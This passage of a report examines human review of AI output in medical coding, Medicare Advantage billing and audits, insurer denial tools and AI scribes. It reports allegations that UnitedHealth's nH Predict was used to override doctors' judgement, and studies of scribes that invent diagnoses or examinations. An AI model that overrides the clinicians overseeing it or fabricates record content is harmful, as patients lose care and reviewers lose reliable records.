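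The simulated coders in these experiments never made a mistake, because their corrections were the experts' labels. Real coders make mistakes, so their corrections would probably be less useful.

### The trial with nine coders

Gao and colleagues also tried CliniCoCo with nine coders from a third hospital, a mix of seniors, juniors and interns. Each coder worked with either the full tool, a plain list of AI suggestions, or no AI. All nine coded the same ten records.

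Both AI modes cut coding time by 30% to 40%, to around 10 to 12 minutes a record. Coders with the full tool were slightly slower but more accurate than those with the plain list, and about three times as good as manual coders at restoring missing diagnoses. Among senior coders, F1 was 0.72 without AI and above 0.93 with the full tool.

That last comparison is much weaker than it looks because nine people spread over three levels of experience and three modes average one person per combination, and nobody worked in more than one mode. The jump from 0.72 to 0.93 may therefore be the difference between two senior coders. The ten records came from a hospital in Hebei province whose data had also trained the model, while the coders worked in Jiangsu. Gao and colleagues note that Chinese provinces follow different coding guidelines, so the tool may have helped partly by showing the coders Hebei's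 practices. The records also contained only codes from a set of 100.

The interns' recall and precision rose by about 0.25 with AI, but they still did worse than the model working alone, so they would probably have scored better by accepting its suggestions unchanged. Corrections improve a system's output only if the person making them is right more often than the system in the cases they change. A hospital that saved these interns' answers as clean labels would make its data worse.

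### Why rare codes stay hard

When Gao and colleagues used every code in their data, micro-F1 was 0.77 at one hospital and 0.73 at the other, but macro-F1 was only 0.25 and 0.20.

Micro-F1 pools decisions across all codes before calculating the score. It equals 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of correct codes assigned, *FP* the number of wrong codes assigned and *FN* the number of correct codes missed. Macro-F1, used in the trade-finance study, is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each code.

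Suppose 90 patients have high blood pressure and ten others each have a different rare disease. A model finds all 90 cases of high blood pressure, misses all ten rare diseases and makes no false suggestions. Its micro-F1 is 180/190, or 0.95. Its macro-F1 is the average of one perfect score and ten zeros, or 0.09.

CliniCoCo performed poorly on rare codes because it had few corrections for them. The system can request more examples of a disease from coders only if its records contain some, and for many codes they contained few or none. Gao and colleagues expect a larger collection to help, but their "full" set had only 671 codes at one hospital and 579 at the other, each under 1% of the codes in ICD-10-CM.

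Corti's *Symphony for Medical Coding*, the company's report on its own product, argues for micro-F1 over macro-F1. When a code appears only once in the test data, a single guess can move its score between 0 and 1, which makes macro-F1 unstable. Macro-F1 can also understate the failure of a model that assigns high blood pressure to every patient, because the error ruins only one code's score among thousands. Both points are fair, but a hospital that looks only at micro-F1 could easily miss that its system fails on most diseases. It needs both scores, and preferably separate results for rare codes.

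### A worked example of routing by confidence

CliniCoCo's slider controls which suggestions a coder sees, while other systems use thresholds to determine whether a coder is involved at all. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) propose two cut-offs. The system accepts anything above the upper one, rejects anything below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

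In this invented case, the cut-offs are 0.90 and 0.10. The patient has pneumonia, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes that has damaged the nerves.

| Possible code | Confidence | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.98 | Accepted | Correct |
| Type 2 diabetes without complications | 0.94 | Accepted | Wrong |
| Bacterial pneumonia, unspecified | 0.71 | Coder | Coder changes it to the bacterium the doctor named |
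| Blood clot in the lung | 0.35 | Coder | Coder rejects it because a scan ruled it out |
| Type 2 diabetes with nerve damage | 0.06 | Rejected | Wrong |

The system can learn from the coder's two good corrections, but the diabetes error never reaches the coder. If the training data contained thousands of patients with uncomplicated diabetes and only a few with nerve damage, the model could well be confident in the wrong code. Without a correction, it would make the same mistake next month with the same confidence.

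A higher threshold catches more of these errors but saves less work. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives figures for a related task on American hospital records, in which a system decides where to send each patient's case and passes uncertain ones to a reviewer. At a threshold of 0.6, the system handled 8% of cases by itself with 86.4% accuracy. Out of 10,000 cases, it would handle about 800 and get about 109 of them wrong. At a threshold of 0.95, it would handle only about 90, with roughly one error.

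Gan and colleagues object to using one threshold for every code, since some mistakes are far more serious than others. They also point out that a single wrong code may force a coder to reread the whole note, so accepting four out of five codes automatically might save almost no reading time. They suggest identifying records that the system can code in full and giving the rest to people. Existing models were far from ready for this. None of six models they discuss got every code right in more than 1.1% of records, compared with 54% for human coders in one small British study.

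CépiDc, the French centre for cause-of-death statistics, combines a rule-based system, neural-network predictions and manual coding (CépiDc, 2026). It directs manual coding particularly at death certificates of special interest for research and public health, regardless of the model's confidence. For deaths in 2018 and 2019, CépiDc (2023) reported that this combination gave the same underlying cause as traditional coding would have in 93.4% of cases.

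### Faster coding, but not clearly better codes

Easy-ICD, a tool for Swedish and Norwegian hospitals, suggests five to seven codes for each note, and the coder chooses among them. Chomutare and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested it with 15 participants who each coded ten long notes and ten short ones. One group used the tool only for the short notes and the other only for the long ones.

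On long notes, coders with the tool were 123 seconds (46%) faster. On short notes, the difference in speed was not significant. Accuracy was higher with the tool (67% against 62% on long notes and 70% against 60% on short ones), but chance could easily explain both differences.

The 46% saving may be too high. The six people who used Easy-ICD on long notes coded short notes without it in a median of 102 seconds, while the nine who used it on short notes took 119, so the six may have been quicker coders. If the tool had the same proportional effect on both kinds of note, the medians would imply a saving of about 27%, and the rest would be a difference between the groups. That assumption may be wrong, since Chomutare and colleagues expected the tool to help more with long notes, but their analysis cannot separate a larger effect on long notes from a difference between the groups. The researchers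 included the tool's developers, and the tool covered only digestive diseases.

In a larger trial, reported in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten certified coders at a Taiwanese hospital rotated between manual coding and three AI models over 13 weeks. Across 10,688 records, the coders were faster with every model. But the weakest model had an F1 of 0.22 on the trial's records, and the one that saved the most time scored 0.53, compared with 0.75 or more for the best model. Such poor suggestions seem unlikely to have saved much work. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because coders used AI more later in the trial (for 37% of records in October and 91% in December) and the main analysis did not adjust for the week. Time saved is therefore weak evidence that the codes were right.

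The Taiwanese models also missed codes absent from their training data, which ended in March 2021, such as the code for a past case of COVID-19. A nationwide switch to a new version of the codes then ended the trial early.

### Looking up the answer

A model trained only on labelled records cannot suggest a code that does not appear in them. The official coding manual has an entry for every code, so several teams have built systems that look codes up in it, much as a coder would.

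The simplest method retrieves similar cases. *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*, a press release from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai about its own research, describes a test on 500 emergency visits. A language model first described the diagnosis in words. The system then found ten similar descriptions among more than a million hospital records, along with how often each occurred, and the model chose one. All nine models tested did better with this step, and in many cases they did better than the doctors' own codes. The test covered only the primary diagnosis of patients who went home, so it left out much of what makes coding hard.

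*Code Like Humans* (2025) follows the official procedure more closely. One language-model agent finds the conditions worth coding, a second searches the alphabetical index, a third checks the detailed list, and a fourth removes codes that cannot appear together. Corti developed this system into its commercial product, Symphony, which also marks the passage in the record that supports each code. Corti reports an F1 of 0.74 on a small public set of simulated clinic visits, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier system. *KREL* (2026) also retrieves candidate codes with their rules and then verifies them.

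In a more independent test, Yock and colleagues compared a classifier trained on labelled records with two lookup systems, a fixed workflow based on the *Code Like Humans* research and their own agent, which could search the manuals in any order. Both lookup systems in this table ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the figures are micro-F1 scores.

| | Rare codes | Common codes | Injury and cause codes |
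|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26–0.44 |
| Fixed lookup workflow | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Free-searching agent | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28–0.36 |

The fixed workflow did more than twice as well as the classifier on rare codes, which suggests that written rules can partly replace missing corrections. But the workflow failed almost completely on injuries, where one code requires others for the cause and place. The free-searching agent recovered some of these, but most of the injury codes it missed had never appeared in its searches. It had looked up and checked most of the wrong codes it submitted. A coder reviewing such a system should therefore look for missing codes and not rely on the agent's own checks. Newer models may do better, and the injury test used only 153 notes.

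Corrections can still help a system that looks things up. In *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026), the AI group at the health company Optum studied its own system. The group turned errors on 25 labelled records into short written lessons. Lessons about missed codes went to the agent that proposes codes, and lessons about wrong codes went to the agent that checks them. The lessons mainly made the system more cautious. On 250 new records, precision for diagnosis codes rose from 36% to 40%, but recall fell from 48% to 45%, and F1 did not change significantly.

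The quality of the "corrections" may be part of the reason. They came from billing records, and the software that wrote the lessons flagged a quarter of the mismatches as involving codes the discharge summary did not seem to support. The coder may have seen evidence elsewhere in the patient's file. A system that learns from such a mismatch could start adding diagnoses it has no evidence for.

### When a correction is a local habit

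Even a careful coder's correction may not apply elsewhere. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared two teams' codes for the same 110 notes. The overlap, measured as in the legal studies, was 73%. It rose only to 77% after professional auditors removed every code they could not defend. In one case, the auditor accepted four codes on which the teams differed. Both teams recorded the patient's constipation, but with different levels of detail, and one added that the patient was unvaccinated against COVID-19, while the other added quadriplegia.

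Some coders record only the main complaint, while others record every condition in the file, and this affects what the hospital can charge. Shing and colleagues call these habits coding style. They described each data source's style with scores from 1 to 5 on ten questions, such as how many background illnesses to include, and put the description in the model's prompt. F1 for diagnosis codes rose by 15 to 26 points on four sets of outpatient records without retraining. It did not improve on hospital stays, perhaps because the team designed the questions around outpatient visits.

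On one of those sets, adding the style to a plain prompt raised its score from 0.48 to 0.70. Corti's score of 0.74 came from the same collection of simulated visits, though the two studies average their scores differently. High scores may partly reflect a match with one team's preferences rather than skill at coding.

How a hospital should use a coder's correction depends on the reason for it. If the record contradicts the suggested code, the system should learn from the correction, whichever hospital it comes from. If the change reflects a local preference, a written instruction is safer than training, because a supervisor can check and change it, as lawyers can with a prompt. Most logs do not show which kind of correction a coder made. Asking coders to select a reason when they change a code would take a few seconds and make the corrections much more useful.

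## Payment incentives and one-sided correction in health insurance

A coder's habits can unintentionally change a hospital's bill. American health insurers also have a financial reason to look harder for some errors than for others. If an insurer corrects only the mistakes that cost it money, its records become more accurate but also more biased in the insurer's favor, and a model trained on them learns that bias.

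The clearest case is Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers now cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, with higher amounts for sicker members. It judges how sick they are from the diagnosis codes that the insurer submits. These payments total over $530 billion a year, according to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

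An insurer can submit a diagnosis code only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it and, for outpatients, the condition affected the patient's care at that visit, according to the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. An insurer can't submit a code just because the patient once had the condition.

### Chart reviews that only add

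In a chart review, an insurer collects doctors' records and pays medical coders to list every condition the records support. It then compares that list with the codes it has already submitted. The insurer gets more money if it adds a supported diagnosis it never submitted, and pays money back if it withdraws a code for which the coders found no support.

The government alleges that Cigna ran such reviews for payment years 2014 to 2019, added the missing codes and left the unsupported ones in place. Cigna paid $172 million in 2023 to settle this and related claims, according to the Justice Department's *Cigna Group to Pay $172 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. It also accepted five years of independent audits. Aetna's March 2026 settlement covers the same kind of allegation for 2015. No court has found either company liable.

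Both settlements also cover codes for morbid obesity, which raise payments. A patient with a body mass index below 35 does not qualify for that diagnosis, and the index is usually in the record. The government alleges that the insurers submitted the code, or failed to withdraw it, for patients whose recorded index was too low. A fixed rule comparing the code with the recorded index would have caught these errors without AI.

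RACmonitor's *Special Bulletin* reports that the health department's inspector general studied chart reviews in 2019 and found that over 99% of them added diagnoses. McCoy (2019), in *What the Inspector General Report on Chart Reviews in Medicare Advantage Says*, replied for an industry group that chart reviews are a tool for confirming a member's health risk, and that plans may use them to delete conditions as well as add them. The rules do allow deletions, but the 99% figure suggests that insurers seldom made them. Doctors may well forget more codes than they wrongly add, which would explain some of the imbalance but is unlikely to explain a ratio this large.

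One-sided review is still difficult to prove in court. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes a government case against Anthem over failure to remove inaccurate codes, in which the expert evidence stage runs until March 2027. In a similar case against UnitedHealth, a court-appointed special master recommended in March 2025 that the company should win because the government lacked evidence that the disputed codes were false. A coder who finds no sign of diabetes in one chart may have missed it, or the evidence may be in another doctor's chart, so automatically deleting every code a reviewer failed to confirm would remove some true diagnoses. But an insurer that has a reason to doubt a code can look for the other chart, and the complaint against Cigna and Aetna is that they kept the money and did not remove the codes.

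Kaiser Permanente's case involved doctors rather than coders. The government alleges that between 2009 and 2018, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not submitted, urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, often months later, and tied bonuses to targets for individual doctors. It also alleges that Kaiser's own doctors and compliance auditors warned that this was wrong. Kaiser paid $556 million in January 2026 and said the settlement "contains no admission of wrongdoing" (Contra Costa Herald, *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations*, 2026). If the allegations are right, thousands of these additions were poor evidence about the patient even though a qualified doctor had approved them, because the doctor had a financial reason to agree.

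In February 2026 the inspector general published its first compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage since 1999. Manatt's *Effective Compliance in Medicare Advantage* lists the failure to remove unsupported codes among the inspector general's top concerns, along with diagnoses that rest only on chart reviews or health assessments. Morgan Lewis' *OIG Issues New Industry Compliance Program Guidance for Medicare Advantage* (2026) adds that the inspector general is suspicious of prompts in electronic records that encourage doctors to raise a patient's risk score. It recommends extra checks on the codes most prone to error, including reviews of the software. Frier Levitt, another law firm, points out that the guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

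### What a model learns from half the corrections

In an invented example, an insurer has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 have heart failure. Doctors recorded the condition for 900 of them and missed 100. They also recorded it for 100 members who do not have it. Each diagnosis code is worth $3,000 a year to the insurer.

| | No review | Only missing codes corrected | Both kinds corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
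| Missing codes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported codes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Members coded with heart failure | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Share of members with the right label | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Overpayment | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |

Before the review, the errors cancel out and Medicare pays the right total. The one-sided review halves the number of wrong labels, which would look like an improvement to a manager who watched only the accuracy figure, but it creates an overpayment of $300,000.

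Suppose the insurer trains a coding model on the records in the middle column. The 100 people with unsupported codes all have swollen ankles and a normal heart scan. Another 100 members have the same findings but no code. Since half of these 200 patients are coded, the model learns to give similar patients a score of about 0.5. If the insurer had corrected both kinds of error, the score would be close to zero.

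The insurer then uses the model to search for more missing codes and sends reviewers every case scored above 0.4. This includes all 100 of the uncoded patients with swollen ankles, although none has heart failure. If reviewers accept the code for 30 of them, 130 of the 200 patients will have it, and the next version of the model will score such patients at about 0.65.

Training on the log of corrections alone would be worse. The log contains 100 additions and no deletions, so a model would have no example in which removing a code was the right answer. More data of the same kind would not help, nor would better coders. According to the government, the coders' reviews at Cigna and Aetna found no support for the bad codes, and the companies introduced the bias afterwards by choosing which results to act on.

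A company can fix the data simply by storing every discrepancy, whether or not it brings in money, and training on all of them. It could check itself by comparing how often it acts on missing codes and on unsupported ones. If reviewers find 500 of each, and the company adds 480 missing codes but withdraws only 12 unsupported ones, those counts are enough to show that its corrections are one-sided, without an accuracy statistic.

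CMS has also tried to reduce the payment for one-sided work. In January 2026 it proposed calculating payments from 2027 without diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, those not tied to a specific visit. Becker's *CMS proposes nearly flat Medicare Advantage payments for 2027* notes that insurers who rely most on such reviews would lose the most. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported limits on these diagnoses but objected to the combined effect of all the payment changes that year. In its final announcement, CMS eliminated certain sources of diagnoses, according to Mondaq's *Ready for 2027*. This approach seems better than telling insurers to be more even-handed, but they can still look for extra codes in records tied to a visit.

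### The government's audits

CMS checks insurers' codes through Risk Adjustment Data Validation audits. It samples a plan's members, asks the insurer for the medical records behind their diagnoses, and has coders decide whether the records support those diagnoses. The audits start from codes the insurer has already submitted, so they are designed to find unsupported codes, which a one-sided chart review leaves in place.

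For years CMS did very few of these audits. CMS (2025) said that its last significant recovery of overpayments followed an audit of payments from 2007. Its completed audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayments of 5% to 8%. Federal estimates put overbilling at about $17 billion a year, and an independent commission that advises Congress put it as high as $43 billion.

In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible plan, about 550 a year instead of about 60. It would check between 35 and 200 records per plan instead of 35, and increase its coders from 40 to about 2,000 by September 2025. The total number of records checked each year would rise from about 2,100 to between about 19,000 and 110,000.

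Under the plan, AI software would flag diagnoses that the records did not seem to support, and coders would check them by hand. After insurers complained about parts of the plan, CMS stated in a January 2026 memo that "human certified medical coders" would make any decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026) adds that CMS had not yet acquired the technology but planned to. CMS also promised to evaluate it fully before using it, according to RISE's *CMS update*.

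This promise protects insurers better than it protects taxpayers. A coder has to confirm a flag before it costs an insurer anything, so coders should catch false alarms. But if coders look only at flagged codes, they never see the unsupported codes that the software doesn't flag, such as the high-confidence diabetes error in the earlier coding example. CMS could avoid this by also giving coders a random sample of unflagged diagnoses, the equivalent of an elusion test in legal document review.

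The larger dispute is over whether CMS can extrapolate from a sample to a whole plan. Suppose coders check 200 members of a plan that has 50,000, and find an average overpayment of $400 each. The insurer repays $80,000 if CMS recovers only the overpayments for those 200, and $20 million if it extrapolates to the whole plan. The smaller sum is unlikely to change how a company reviews its charts. Extrapolation requires a large enough sample, since the margin of error with 35 members is about 2.4 times as wide as with 200.

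A 2023 CMS rule provided for extrapolation from payment year 2018 onwards. It also removed an adjustment that insurers wanted, as AHA's *CMS finalizes rule on Medicare Advantage risk adjustment data validation* explains. CMS sets its rates using diagnoses from traditional Medicare, which also contain errors, and insurers argue that audits should account for those errors. Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule. In a brief supporting Humana, AHIP (2026) argues that the public never had a chance to comment on CMS's legal reasons for refusing the adjustment. The government has appealed and says it will obey the ruling in the meantime.

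CMS is still running the audits, but behind schedule. It had planned to finish those for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026, but by then it was only about to start on 2020. Insurers had until 28 August 2026 to send in their records for that year. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*, CMS said in the instructions that it had not decided whether to extrapolate. On 16 November 2026 it proposed new audit rules, which it expects to bring in about $9 billion for each payment year. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) stresses that this figure is an estimate and that the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026), the same package would require insurers to report doctors and other providers they suspect of fraud.

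Other checks of the codes' accuracy gave conflicting results. The inspector general audited one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan and found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Two months earlier, UnitedHealth had announced that an outside review found support in patients' records for almost 97% of the diagnoses from its home-visit programme, according to *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Both findings could be true, since they concern different sets of diagnoses. Even a 3% error rate matters in a programme of this size if nearly all the errors raise payments.

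### Denials and the doctor's signature

An insurer gains from coding errors that make its members look sicker. When it decides whether to pay for care, it gains from the opposite error, refusing care that the policy covers. Here too, insurers rely on an expert to approve the output.

Cigna's PxDx system checks a claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If the claim doesn't match the list, the system prepares a denial for a company doctor to sign. Using internal documents, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

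Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost services, and that it matches codes and does not use AI. It also says that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment. That last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

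Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for oversight. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot have compared it with a medical record, so the signature is not evidence that the denial was right.

The nH Predict tool, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, predicts how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit by comparing the patient with millions of earlier ones. Ross and Herman reported for STAT in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If staff follow such a target, the tool's predictions will look accurate whatever happens to the patient, because the recorded length of stay is no longer independent evidence of how long the patient needed.

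Families of two UnitedHealth members who had died brought a class action in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors and knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue, partly because UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Humana members have brought a similar case about the same tool. These rulings concern whether the cases may proceed and do not establish how either insurer used the tool.

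### Why appeals teach so little

The 90% figure in the Minnesota case comes from appeals. The families say that more than nine in ten appeals succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Those who did may have had the strongest cases, so the figure cannot be taken as the error rate for denials that were not appealed.

Appeals are more common across Medicare Advantage as a whole, but they have the same weakness. Insurers made nearly 53 million decisions on requests for advance approval in 2024, according to a count by the health research group KFF that AHA reports. In 2023, according to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed decisions.

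Out of every 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal. Insurers reversed about 96 of these denials and upheld 21. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if the 883 that nobody appealed were all right, to 97.9%, if they were all wrong. The true rate is presumably well inside those limits, but the appeals alone do not show where. The limits also assume that insurers decided every appeal correctly.

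An insurer that used this record as a training signal would probably label the 96 reversals as mistakes and the other 904 denials as correct. If the untested denials were wrong a third as often as the appealed ones, about 240 of those 904 labels would be false. The training data would then contain about two and a half times as many wrong denials labeled correct as labeled mistakes. The model would also learn most from patients with the time, health and help to appeal, and least from patients such as a frail person who left a nursing unit early because the family could not afford the stay while disputing the denial.

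Insurers save money when patients don't appeal wrong denials, and the lack of appeals makes those denials look correct. ProPublica found an internal document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, a system can be wrong very often and still receive few corrections.

Appeals are still useful for fixing individual cases, and a cluster of reversals for one treatment is a good reason to look at the rule behind the denials. But to estimate an error rate, an insurer needs a validation sample that includes unchallenged denials. The sample should also include approvals, since patients don't appeal the mistaken ones.

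### What California and Medicare require

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the relevant field, to deny care as medically unnecessary. If an insurer uses AI in the process, the tool must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and cannot rely only on group data. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically.

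The requirement to use individual circumstances is the most valuable part, because it addresses the complaint that nH Predict substituted a statistical average for a patient's needs. The requirement for a doctor is weaker than it sounds, because doctors already signed the PxDx denials. Without some evidence of what the doctor read, or a check on a sample of the decisions, an insurer could comply with very little review. The Act's reach is also limited, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage, the coverage at issue in the nH Predict cases.

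Medicare is testing AI-assisted review in its traditional programme. The WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it for six years. Technology companies review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or skip that step and have the claim reviewed before payment. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, and a doctor whose request is refused can submit it again.

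CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A company therefore loses income when it approves something unnecessary and may gain when it refuses something the patient needed, unless the doctor resubmits or appeals. Chart review has the same problem in the opposite direction. The human clinician and the quality adjustment are supposed to offset the incentive to refuse, but they can do so only if CMS measures wrongful refusals directly. A count of successful appeals would miss most of them, for the reasons above.

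The savings from WISeR will not show whether it works, because spending falls whether a company stops a useless operation or a useful one.

### AI-written records and larger bills

AI documentation tools could make one-sided correction unnecessary by adding diagnoses before anyone submits a code. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported that after its doctors began using an ambient scribe, the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk payments rose by 14%. The work its doctors billed for, measured on Medicare's standard scale, rose by 11%.

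Higher bills may reflect better records. A doctor might discuss a patient's diabetes, heart disease and kidney trouble in a 15-minute visit, then type a note about only the diabetes. An AI scribe would record all three. The patient had the same conditions before the scribe was used, so the earlier bill was too low. Hospitals have a legitimate interest in complete records, and so do patients, whose next doctor will read the note.

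The other reading is overbilling. A scribe may turn a passing remark about an old illness into a current diagnosis, or suggest the best-paid of several defensible codes. Doctors who would notice an invented drug may be less likely to delete a true but irrelevant condition, particularly when it raises the bill. The inspector general's suspicion of prompts in electronic records applies here. Software can now do during a visit what the government accused Kaiser of doing months afterward.

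National figures do not separate the two. CMS (2026) expects Medicare Advantage risk scores to rise by 2.45% in 2027 because of the underlying trend in coding, but that trend began long before AI scribes and includes honest improvements as well as other changes. Riverside's figures compare doctors before and after they adopted a tool, so other changes in the same period could account for part of the rise.

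Auditors will find it harder than in older chart reviews to tell whether AI tools are completing the record or inflating it. An auditor checks whether the record supports the code. When the same software drafts the record and proposes the code, the two will usually agree, even if the doctor never treated the condition, so the code has to be checked against the visit itself. Coders could compare a random sample of bills with recordings of the consultations, without knowing which ones involved AI, and count the codes justified by the visit but missing from the bill, as well as the unjustified codes on the bill. If the tools mainly complete the record, missing codes should fall and unjustified codes should stay flat, but if they inflate it, unjustified codes will rise.

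## Clinicians checking AI-drafted notes and messages

The clinician who signs an AI-written record was at the visit, so they should be a much better reviewer than an auditor who reads it months later with little to compare it with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *One note in three* that British regulators rely on the clinician's review as grounds for not treating an AI scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device.

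*From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, argues that having doctors review AI-drafted notes works only if they are good at finding errors and actually do the review. Studies of scribes in use mostly measure how much time doctors save and how burdened they feel, not how well they find errors or whether they review the notes.

### From a recorded visit to a draft note

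*For the record*, a research review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), describes the two stages in which an AI scribe works. Speech recognition first turns the recording into a transcript that shows who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note, and some products also use the patient's existing record. In one comparison, the first draft of a note for a 15-minute visit took about a minute. The clinician edits and approves the draft before it goes into the record.

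The usual measure of the first stage is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Professional human transcribers score about 6%, and in a test on dictated orthodontic records the best commercial system scored 5.4%. A low error rate can still hide a dangerous error. In the same test, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems also tend to drop sounds like "mm-hm", which may be the patient's whole answer to a question. They make more errors with Black patients than with white ones.

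The second stage needs judgement, because a note should leave out most of what people say. Scribes make different choices, and when several processed the same visit, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that 1.47% of note sentences contain something the source does not support, usually called a hallucination, and that 3.45% of transcript sentences contain something the note wrongly omits. Of the hallucinated sentences, 44% could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That works out at about 0.65 harmful hallucinations per 100 note sentences and 0.58 harmful omissions per 100 transcript sentences. Since a transcript normally has many more sentences than the note, harmful omissions are probably more common than harmful hallucinations in any one visit.

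### What physicians found in their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot that the University of California, Davis, ran in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they reported that the scribe had recorded something from the visit wrongly or attributed it to the wrong person.

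The physicians also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, meaning a serious or imminent risk. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. Taylor described the other 94.7% as free from significant errors, although only 68% raised no concern.

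The 94.7% figure means that about one draft in 19 contained a serious error, so a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would meet one roughly every day. If the 356 drafts were typical, the drafts of all 7,545 notes contained about 400 serious errors, though sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from about 250 to 620. The physicians also judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They counted an omission when the draft left out something they would have written themselves, so they could not count omissions of anything they had forgotten.

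These figures are for drafts, and the pilot did not measure how many errors remained in signed notes. The vendor's editing log is only indirect evidence of this. Across 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

The number of unedited notes is less alarming than it looks, because far more drafts raised no concern than went unedited. Physicians must therefore have edited many notes that had nothing dangerous in them. Heavy editing doesn't show that they caught the dangerous errors, either. Correcting a metformin dose in a 400-word note changes one word, or 0.25% of the text, and a physician can rewrite half a note for style and leave the dose wrong. Taylor suggests that hospitals watch for changes in the share of unedited notes, as an early sign that physicians have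 become less vigilant. The share is easy to track and worth watching, though it would also rise if the scribe got better.

### A census of three scribes

In the summer of 2026, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The team wrote 40 of the consultations itself, and some were recordings of real clinicians, with actors as patients in the British recordings. AI models checked the notes. One model searched each note 12 times, 11 of them for a specific kind of failure, and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 errors in 177 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure.

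Many of the failures would be hard to spot in a well-written note. One scribe replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which might have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, yet the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination".

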